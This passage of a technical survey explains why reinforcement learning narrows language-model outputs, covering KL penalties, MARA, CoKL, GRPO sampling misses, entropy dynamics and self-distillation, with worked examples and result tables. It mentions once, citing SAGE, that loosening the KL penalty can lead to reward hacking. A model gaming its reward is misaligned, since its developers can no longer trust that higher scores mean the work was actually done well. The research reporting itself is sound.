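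He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 correct. The model being trained receives only the previous token as input, so it has no direct access to the first token when it generates the last. The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained model's entropy was 1.10 nats, and three sequences accounted for 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the entropy was 0.22 nats, and a single sequence accounted for 97%. Fitting the same model to the filtered one with forward KL avoided the collapse, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, up from 35% at the start.

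In this example the target is broad, and the narrowing comes from reverse KL combined with a limited model, as in the first explanation. But limited capacity was not the only cause. Dymetman also trained a model that could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. That model still collapsed at small β when training began from the base model. Starting training from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

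An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues raises the same difficulty with a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Under the formula, 1 should keep its initial lead without 2 disappearing. Unless the base model almost never produced a 2, these runs became more concentrated on one number than their target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes losses of this kind to how training on average reward proceeds.

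### The target under a forward-KL penalty

A developer who wants to protect variety might replace the penalty with β × KL(π_ref || π). This changes the optimum itself. Increasing π(y) slightly now changes the objective at a rate of

R(y) + β π_ref(y) / π(y)

At the optimum this rate must be the same for every reply, since otherwise moving probability from one reply to another would help. Calling the shared rate Λ and solving for π(y) gives

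π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is higher than the highest reward, and its exact value is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward replies.)

Under a forward-KL penalty, replies with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio, so switching from reverse KL does not help the rare answer in the 15-to-1 example. Unequal rewards have a milder effect than under reverse KL. Suppose there are only two replies, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, forward KL makes the better reply 2.4 times as likely as the other, close to the 2.7 under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, the ratio is 200 to 1 instead of 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, forward KL also keeps every reply at or above β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, a floor that reverse KL does not provide.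 This floor is low when β is small. At 200 to 1, a hundred samples would probably not include the second reply.

The first version of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper attributed coverage mainly to β and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than to the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of penalty among the things that define the target. The numbers above fit the conference version's wording better.

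Adding a forward-KL penalty also does not turn the whole objective into a forward KL. Minimising forward KL to a fixed target h pushes π(y) up at a rate of h(y)/π(y), plus a constant shared by all replies. To match the rate given above, h(y) would have to equal β π_ref(y) + R(y) π(y), plus a constant times π(y). Unless the reward is constant, this expression depends on π(y), so the target would change with every update. The reward term is still an average over what the model writes, so a good answer that the model has stopped writing adds nothing to it, and only the penalty can bring that answer back.

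The mass-covering argument therefore does not automatically apply to a penalty added to a reward. It does apply to the forward-KL version of DPH-RL, because Li, Zhou and colleagues use no reward on the questions where they apply the penalty, so their results are weaker evidence about a forward-KL penalty that competes with a reward on the same question. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) add in *SAGE* that loosening or replacing the usual penalty can raise pass@k but often destabilizes training, leading to reward hacking or lower pass@1.

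Minimising a true forward KL to π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on replies drawn from π*, but nobody can sample from π* directly. Some methods generate many replies, keep the best and fine-tune on those, which GX-Chen and colleagues interpret as approximately minimising the forward KL.

### Rewards that favour familiar text

In creative tasks, many replies may be equally good, and the ratio formula suggests that they should keep their reference proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do not, because people who rate replies tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

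R(y) = quality(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where the reference model's log-probability serves as a measure of how typical a reply is. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power above one, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose a model tells four jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.89 nats even though the jokes are equally good.

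Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They tested whether a base model's log-likelihood predicted which reply had the higher helpfulness rating in 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A reply's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less typical than the other reply to one standard deviation more typical. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. One of these datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people, and another was a mixture of sources.

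The preference for probable text seems real, but how much sharpening it causes is less certain. Even when two replies are equally correct, the more probable one may also be clearer or more complete. The units also don't match, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For two replies of 200 tokens each, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. At β = 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.03 instead of 6.7, so there would be hardly any sharpening. At β = 0.001, it would be 3.85.

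Their remedy changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. In creative writing this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting, so much of the variety must still be in the model. But the remedy would presumably help whatever had caused the narrowing, so its success is not evidence for typicality bias in particular. The bias also does not make collapse inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied output than the target data on some datasets.

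### MARA: changing the target

If the target is too narrow, a developer can define a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which alters the rewards and leaves the rest of the training algorithm alone:

1. The model writes a batch of replies, and the reward function scores them.
2. Replies that score at least some threshold count as good. If the range of rewards is unknown, the threshold can be an upper percentile of the batch.
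3. The good reply with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, z.
4. Every good reply y receives a new reward, R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]. The other replies keep their original rewards.
5. The algorithm makes its usual update with the new rewards.

The new reward cancels each good reply's own reference probability in the formula for the optimum, so all good replies end up with the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β), where z is the anchor. The change in reward is small when β is small. If the reference model makes the anchor 15 times as likely as another correct answer, the rarer answer receives an extra reward of β log 15, or 0.0027 at β = 0.001.

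On the two-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then tested it on creative prompts with a different reward model. They added MARA to an algorithm similar to RLOO, a relative of GRPO.

| | Test reward | Distinct answers per prompt | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
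| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the advantage of the reverse-KL version over RLOO could be due to chance. The forward-KL version's advantage is clearer. Neither version restored semantic diversity to its level before training.

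A third test used models that generate molecules for drug discovery, where the aim is to find many different candidates within a fixed number of evaluations. On two tasks, each with two score thresholds, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method. The number of structurally distinct groups hardly changed in three of the four comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in the other.

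These results may arise because MARA's target gives the same probability to every good string of text. A solution that the model can phrase in a thousand ways therefore gets a thousand times the probability of a solution with only one phrasing. Under MARA, the reference model also no longer lowers the probability of odd replies that score above the threshold, so the method depends more on a reliable reward.

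### CoKL: protecting only the correct answers

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes correctness-conditioned KL regularisation (CoKL), which keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers instead of equalising them. The method starts by splitting the forward KL into three parts:

KL(π_ref || π) = KL between the two shares of correct answers + q × KL among correct answers + (1 − q) × KL among incorrect answers

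where q is again the reference model's share of correct answers. The part about shares holds the model's accuracy near its starting level, and the part about incorrect answers preserves the mix of mistakes. CoKL drops both and penalises only the KL among correct answers. At its optimum the model is always correct, however large β is. With q = 0.5 and β = 1, an ordinary forward-KL penalty has its optimum at 71% correct and a reverse-KL penalty at 73%.

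The paper also proves that, at their optima, both ordinary penalties preserve the reference model's proportions among correct answers. In theory, CoKL therefore offers no more variety among correct answers than they do. But it lets a developer use a strong penalty without giving up accuracy, which may keep the model from losing correct answers during training, before it reaches the optimum.

Before training, the reference model answers each question several times, and the developer stores the correct replies. During training, an extra loss raises the probability of these stored replies and lowers the probability of the correct replies that the model being trained currently writes. The two effects cancel when the model's correct replies occur in the same proportions as the stored ones.

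In a small simulated task with several correct actions per question, the researchers compared methods at settings that gave about 96% accuracy. CoKL covered more of the correct actions than entropy, forward-KL, reverse-KL or Jensen–Shannon regularisation. They then took Qwen3 models already trained on maths, trained them on chat, and measured how much of the maths they retained. In the table, 100 means no loss and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty:

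| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, all replies | 68.4 | 26.4 | −340.1 |
| Forward KL, all replies | 70.9 | 72.9 | 45.3 |
| Forward KL, correct replies only | 73.6 | 73.3 | 43.1 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 75.1 | 45.8 |

Models trained with CoKL also learned the chat task at least as well as those trained with no penalty. But the large differences in maths are between reverse KL and the other methods. CoKL scored between 1.1 points lower and 2.7 points higher than forward KL applied only to correct replies. These scores are average accuracies, so they measure how much skill the models kept rather than variety. The only direct evidence that CoKL preserves variety comes from the simulated task.

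## Third explanation: learning from the model's own samples

In the two-number experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, most models ended up more concentrated than the target their training objective defined. The third explanation attributes this to the training process. A model learning from rewards can only reinforce replies it samples, so a common reply has more chances to be reinforced than a rare one that earns the same reward. As a result, two training runs with the same optimum can keep different amounts of variety.

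### One update on three replies

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A and B are correct and earn a reward of 1, C is wrong and earns 0, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.9. A reply's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.1 for A and B and −0.9 for C. If each reply has its own logit, the exact gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is

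probability(reply) × advantage(reply)

With a step size of 1, one update has this effect:

| Reply | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.600 | 0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| B (correct) | 0.300 | 0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| C (wrong) | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

The model writes A twice as often as B, so A's logit rises twice as much, and the ratio of A's probability to B's goes from 2 to 2.06. B becomes slightly less likely even though it is correct, because under a softmax a reply gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change, which is 0.036 here.

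These small steps add up. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is about 4 times as likely as B, and by the time C has fallen to 0.1%, A is about 10 times as likely. The drift slows as wrong replies become rarer, because it depends on them. If every reply were correct, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change.

The result depends on how the algorithm measures the size of a step. The ordinary gradient measures it by the change in the logits, while the natural gradient measures it by the change in the distribution. For a softmax, using the natural gradient removes the probability from the formula, so the logits change in proportion to the advantages alone (0.1, 0.1 and −0.9). The probabilities of A and B therefore grow by the same factor, their ratio stays at 2, and training approaches probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, the same distribution as Dymetman's filtered model. Real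 language models follow neither rule exactly, because different replies share the same weights and most training uses optimisers that rescale the gradient in other ways.

### Rare replies that the group never contains

In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a few samples. Suppose GRPO samples one A and one C, and the update raises A's logit by 0.1 and lowers C's by 0.1. B's logit stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.300 to 0.285 because A's probability has grown. The total probability of a correct reply still rises, from 0.900 to 0.914.

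Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often an update misses a rare correct reply in this way. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose replies are all correct or all wrong, so a harmful miss requires a mixed group that lacks the rare reply. If the model is correct with probability μ, produces the rare correct reply with probability τ and samples N replies, the chance of such a miss is

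(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For μ = 0.6 and τ = 0.02, the chance that a group produces an update without including the rare reply is 46% with 2 samples, 84% with 8, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. The risk is highest for medium-sized groups because small groups often produce no update and large groups usually include the rare reply.

Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths with different group sizes. They also tested the models on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions:

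| | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 70.5 | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 67.3 |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 | 17.7 | 61.7 |

All figures are percentages. The likelihood of correct solutions that the base model rarely wrote also fell most with groups of 8 and least with groups of 2.

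The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in each group by (1 − share correct)^γ, so questions the model already answers well have less influence. With γ = 0.5 and groups of 8, it raised pass@256 on maths to 70.3% and pass@1 to 38.6%. But lowering the learning rate alone raised pass@256 to 69.2%, with pass@1 at 37.8%. The lower rate avoided most of the loss with groups of 8 without changing which replies the groups contained, so missed replies may explain only part of that loss.

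Pass@256 can also fall for reasons other than a loss of alternative solutions. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes that each had exactly one correct answer, and pass@k still declined during part of the training because the models had become less likely to solve some of the mazes.

Training on the model's own samples does not always have this effect. In Zucchet and Linderman's distillation experiments, student-written text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written text. One likely reason is that the teacher supplied probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so the student also got feedback on tokens it had not sampled, whereas a reward covers only the replies the model wrote.

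### The covariance formula for entropy

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how much entropy each update removes. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless developers intervened. They derived the approximation

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π, advantage)

where η is the step size, π is the model's probability for a token or reply, and the covariance is over the model's own samples. The covariance is positive when likely outputs tend to have higher advantages than unlikely ones. Training then makes the likely outputs likelier still, and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive during training and matched the measured changes in entropy. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate software, adds that the reductions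 compound, since each update samples from a model that the previous one has already narrowed.

This version of the formula applies to the natural gradient, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) assumes in its derivation. For the ordinary gradient, *CE-GPPO* (2025) replaces the advantage with π × advantage. In the example with three replies, the covariance is then 0.024, so an update of step size 1 should lower the entropy from 0.898 to 0.874 nats. The exact calculation gives the same result to three decimal places.

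Entropy can fall without correct alternatives disappearing. With the natural gradient, the entropy in the example would fall to 0.64 nats as the model stopped producing C, while A and B kept their ratio of 2 to 1.

*No Free Lunch* also applies the formula to training without an external judge. If the reward is the average log-probability the model assigns its own reply, the most likely replies tend to get the highest rewards. The covariance is then positive and entropy falls with each update, whether or not the replies are correct.

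Later measurements support the formula less than the original ones did. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found correlations of about 0 to 0.05 between the covariance estimate and the measured change in entropy for three Qwen models. Their own estimate, computed separately at each token position, had correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

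Hao and colleagues blame the covariance estimate's assumption that entropy is the same for all questions in a batch. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to another simplification in the derivation, which treats the model as a table of separate logits. In a transformer, updating one token's logit also changes many others.

According to Hao and colleagues, rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it, while penalising has the opposite effects. The dividing line is roughly a probability of e^(−entropy), which is 0.41 in the example with three replies, so reinforcing A lowers entropy, while reinforcing B would raise it. Most of the tokens in a correct reply are ones the model already found likely. When Hao and colleagues trained only on correct replies, entropy collapsed quickly, but it stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

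Another possible cause is clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, and clipping makes it ignore further changes to tokens whose probabilities have already moved by more than a set fraction. The limit on increases mostly affects unlikely tokens, because even a small absolute increase is large relative to their probability. Clipping therefore blocks some updates that would raise entropy. When Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised this limit from 20% to 28% in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, entropy rose during training instead of falling. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also reports that clipping affects entropy in ways that contradict the covariance prediction.

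But clipping can't be the whole cause. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates per batch, with a version that made only one and so never trained on outdated samples. In both, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps and soon came close to zero.

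A model can become more accurate without its entropy collapsing. Cui and colleagues fitted performance as b − a × exp(entropy), which implies that improvement stops when the entropy runs out. Jin, Gao and colleagues got around this limit by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial level, and accuracy on a set of competition problems ended up higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. They also found that models with higher entropy gave more diverse replies, so the loss of entropy in these runs affected more than wording.

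### Inverse probability scaling

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger claim, that collapse is unavoidable when the objective is average reward. Its main theorem describes training in very small steps on a softmax over outcomes. For any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ × advantageᵢ − pⱼ × advantageⱼ

For A and B in the earlier example, the rate is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03. The paper describes a feedback loop in which the leading outcome receives the larger update, becomes more common and then receives a still larger one.

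This explanation works well for two equally good replies, but the paper also claims that the process is irreversible in general. If the leading reply earns 0.9 and a rival earns 1.0, the average reward approaches 0.9 from above as the leader takes over, so the leader's advantage becomes negative while the rival's stays positive. With exact gradients, the rival would eventually overtake the leader. In practice, the rival may have become so rare that the model never samples it, but that problem comes from sampling rather than the objective.

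A KL penalty also changes the conclusion. With a reverse-KL penalty, A and B keep their 2-to-1 ratio at the optimum. The paper accepts that a penalty can oppose the collapse but argues that it needs careful tuning. This argument has some support, because reverse KL pushes most weakly on a reply that has already become rare.

The proposed fix is to divide each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. An outcome that is half as common then receives twice the reward when it appears. In the three-reply example, the logit changes become −0.2 for A, +0.4 for B and −0.2 for C, and training leads to probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In general, outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards.

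The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates these probabilities from the sampled group. If a group of eight contains five A's, two B's and one C, each A gets a reward of 1 / 0.625 = 1.6, each B gets 1 / 0.25 = 4, and C gets 0. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extremely large rewards.

One test of IPS-GRPO used a grid with several equally good regions, where the ideal model visits each point in proportion to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO converged on one of the four best regions even with an entropy bonus, while IPS-GRPO found all four and reduced the distance from the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

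Applying this to open-ended text is harder because it requires deciding which replies count as the same outcome. If every different string is its own outcome, nearly every reply in a group appears only once, so the scaling multiplies all rewards by the same number. If the outcome is the final answer to a maths problem, all correct solutions count as the same outcome, and the method does nothing to preserve different approaches. A correct reply that is missing from the sample still earns no reward.

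### Why on-policy training forgets less

Training on the model's own samples also has the benefit that it cannot pull the model directly towards text it would never write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning therefore damages a model's existing skills less than supervised fine-tuning does.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either GRPO with no KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning. For maths and chemistry, the fine-tuning answers came from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. They measured forgetting by scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. With GRPO, these scores stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. With supervised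 fine-tuning, they fell substantially, most steeply in the maths experiment. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same difference.

Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues then tested, the best predictor of forgetting was KL(initial model || trained model), measured on prompts from the new task. They tested it most thoroughly with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could do the task perfectly in many ways. Forgetting meant a loss of accuracy on images of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for KL in the other direction and at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. In the language models, the same measure explained 71%.

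Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples and penalises bad ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry task. Using the model's own samples mattered more for preserving old skills than penalising bad ones. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that did use wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

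In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than GRPO when its labels came from whichever perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the initial model. Reinforcement learning therefore has no special protection against forgetting beyond the fact that training on the model's own samples usually keeps the model near where it started.

*RL's Razor* also has a theorem that seems to contradict the three-reply example. For rewards of 0 and 1, it states that policy-gradient training converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the initial one, as measured by KL(trained || initial). For the three replies, that model has probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so A and B would keep their ratio. The difference comes from how completely each step fits its target. The proof alternates between two steps:

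1. Take the current model's distribution and remove the wrong replies.
2. Fit the model to the result exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

An ordinary gradient update moves the model only part of the way to its target and leaves the ratio of A to B at 2.06. The next update starts from that model, so its target also has a ratio of 2.06 and the drift becomes permanent. The theorem applies most directly to methods that fully refit the model each round. The researchers caution that neural networks do not meet its assumptions exactly.

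Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning in other models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised models learned from correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the others learned through GRPO. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, which also included maths and safety tests:

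| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

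All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement. GRPO included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

Chen and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. When all the answers came from the initial model, forgetting was still severe. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent.

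*RL's Razor* implies that the initial model's correct answers should be an almost ideal target, because they come from the closest perfectly accurate distribution. But the KL from the initial model reached 39.3 for the Llama model trained on them, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. The model had moved much further than the target required, perhaps because it learned the particular stored answers as well as the task. KL also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and tasks.

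To explain their results, Chen and colleagues simulated old and new skills as two peaks in a distribution. When the model could represent only one peak, training with reverse KL lost slightly more of the overlap with the old peak than training with forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). When the model already had two peaks, reverse KL moved one to the new target and left the other almost intact, while forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12. Lambert explains the experimental results in the same terms. However, the forward-KL run used a learning rate 15 times higher, because the model failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate. In another simulation, the model trained with reverse KL also forgot the old peak when the new one was far away. The simulations also changed the direction of the KL and the source of the samples together, so they cannot show which of the two protects old skills.

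### Other tasks, or other ways of doing the same task

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model, and with the DPH-RL experiments, in which models trained without a forward-KL penalty could no longer solve some problems they had solved before. Much of the conflict comes from what the studies measure. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly test whether a model still gives correct answers on other tasks, so a model that used to solve a problem in five ways and now uses only one can get the same score.

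Plyusov and colleagues found that accuracy and variety can move in opposite directions even on tasks outside the training data. With groups of 8, training on maths raised the success rate of a single attempt on other tasks from 9.3% to 17.1%, but the share of those problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.7% to 55.9%. DPH-RL's pass@k tests also measured whether the model solved a problem at least once in k attempts.

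The supervised fine-tuned models in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* mostly learned from another model's answers, which can move a model far from where it began. A model trained on its own samples can forget less than those models and still lose some of what the initial model could do.

A model can also lose a rare solution almost entirely while changing little overall. Suppose a model solves a problem in an unusual way 2% of the time, and training reduces this to 0.02% while leaving the proportions among its other replies unchanged. The KL from the initial model to the trained one is only about 0.07 nats. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the two smallest models moved by 0.4 to 71 nats under GRPO, so the change from losing one rare solution would be small by comparison.

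In the digit experiment in *RL's Razor*, training that kept more ways of doing the new task also kept more of the old one. In one supervised version, the researchers labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which taught the network only one of the correct answers for each digit. The labels that caused the least forgetting preserved the network's original spread over correct digits. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* reports whether the same link holds for the different ways a language model can answer a question.

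## Why self-distillation narrows a model further

In experiments from 2026, self-distillation narrowed models more than GRPO did on several tasks, although it should narrow them less because the teacher also scores tokens the student did not sample. The likely cause is the teacher's extra context, which leads it to score replies that resemble that context above others that are just as good.

### How the methods work

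Three groups published versions of the method in January 2026. In self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher re-scores the student's answer after receiving feedback on it. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which is designed for maths problems with worked solutions and uses a reference solution instead of feedback. The student gets only the problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, also gets the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It then scores each token of the student's text as if it had written the text itself, and training moves the student towards those scores.

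The largest gaps between teacher and student often concern style rather than mathematics. OPSD therefore caps how much any single vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a position.

The third version is self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The three methods differ in these choices:

| | Extra context | Teacher's weights | Divergence used |
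|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A reference solution | Frozen | Forward KL |
| SDFT | A demonstration for the same prompt | A moving average of the student's | Forward KL |
| SDPO | Feedback, or a correct answer from the same batch | A moving average, or a mixture with the initial model | Jensen–Shannon |

The method works only if the context makes the model a better teacher without moving it far from the initial model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task of choosing the right software tool. The model succeeded in 42% of cases on its own and in all of them with a demonstration. Its KL divergence from the initial model was 0.68 nats with the demonstration in its prompt, versus 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. These averages suggest that such a teacher should cause little forgetting, but they don't measure the effect on rare correct replies.

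### A target tilted towards the demonstration

As with on-policy distillation in general, learning from this teacher is equivalent to reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues write the implied reward for a whole reply as

implied reward(y) = log model(y | demonstration) − log model(y)

A reply earns a high reward if the demonstration makes it much more probable. This log-ratio can be called the demonstration's support for the reply. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, worked out what happens when training averages over many correct demonstrations. Their objective adds the reverse KL to the teacher, averaged over demonstrations, to β times the reverse KL to the reference model. With a frozen teacher, the optimum is

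π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( average support(y) / (1 + β) ) / Z

This has the same form as the optimum for reinforcement learning, with support in place of reward. The sum 1 + β appears because the objective contains two divergences, with weights of 1 and β. For two replies, the formula gives

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [support(y₁) − support(y₂)] / (1 + β)

where each support is an average over demonstrations. Suppose two replies are both correct, the reference model gives the first twice the probability of the second, and the first has one nat more support. The ratio at the optimum is 2e, or 5.4 to 1, at β = 0, and 3.3 to 1 at β = 1. Under reinforcement learning with equal rewards, it would stay at 2 to 1 for any β.

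The factor 1/(1 + β) is never more than 1, so it cannot magnify a small gap in support the way a small β does in reinforcement learning. But support adds up over the tokens of a reply. If demonstrations support one 200-token reply more than another by only 0.02 nats per token, the total gap is 4 nats, and at β = 0 the ratio of the two replies' probabilities grows 55-fold.

Common replies tend to have more support because they make up more of the demonstrations. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly in two ways, and uses approach A two-thirds of the time and approach B one-third. Seeing an A solution raises the probability of A to 0.9, and seeing a B solution lowers it to 0.2. If the demonstrations come from the model's own replies, two-thirds of them use A. The average support is then 0.31 nats higher for A than for B, and the ratio of A to B rises from 2 to 2.7 at β = 0.

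The formula does not guarantee narrowing, because a rare reply with more support than a common one would become more likely relative to it. The formula also has no reward term, so correctness matters only through the choice of demonstrations, and a wrong reply that closely resembles a correct one can gain probability too.

### A simulation, a graph task and science questions

To test the idea, Nicolicioiu and colleagues first simulated a choice among 100 actions, divided into four equal groups, with rewards for actions in the first and third. The simulated teacher took the student's probabilities and raised them near a correct action that the student had sampled. GRPO covered both rewarded groups whenever it had a KL penalty. Self-distillation settled on the rewarded group that the initial model slightly favoured, at every β tested.

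The formula implies that a large enough β would keep the model near its initial proportions. The simulated model probably moved further from them because the teacher and demonstrations changed along with it. The simulation also assumed that a demonstration favours similar actions, so it doesn't show whether language models behave that way.

The second test used Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt described a graph in which several chains of nodes led away from a start node. The nodes in one chain might all be birds and those in another all fruits. Each chain ended in a shape. The model was given the name of a shape that two of the chains reached, and had to write a path to it. Some correct paths in the training graphs had 11 nodes and others had 15, so a model could do well by learning only the shorter ones.

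Self-distilled models had good accuracy with one attempt, and the best of any method on larger graphs where every path had 20 nodes, but extra attempts hardly helped. They failed almost completely on a third set of graphs, where the researchers had removed an edge from the chains leading to one of the two targets so that fewer routes worked. Across 64 replies per graph, they also used fewer kinds of chain than models trained with GRPO, which used fewer than models trained with GRPO and a bonus for variety.

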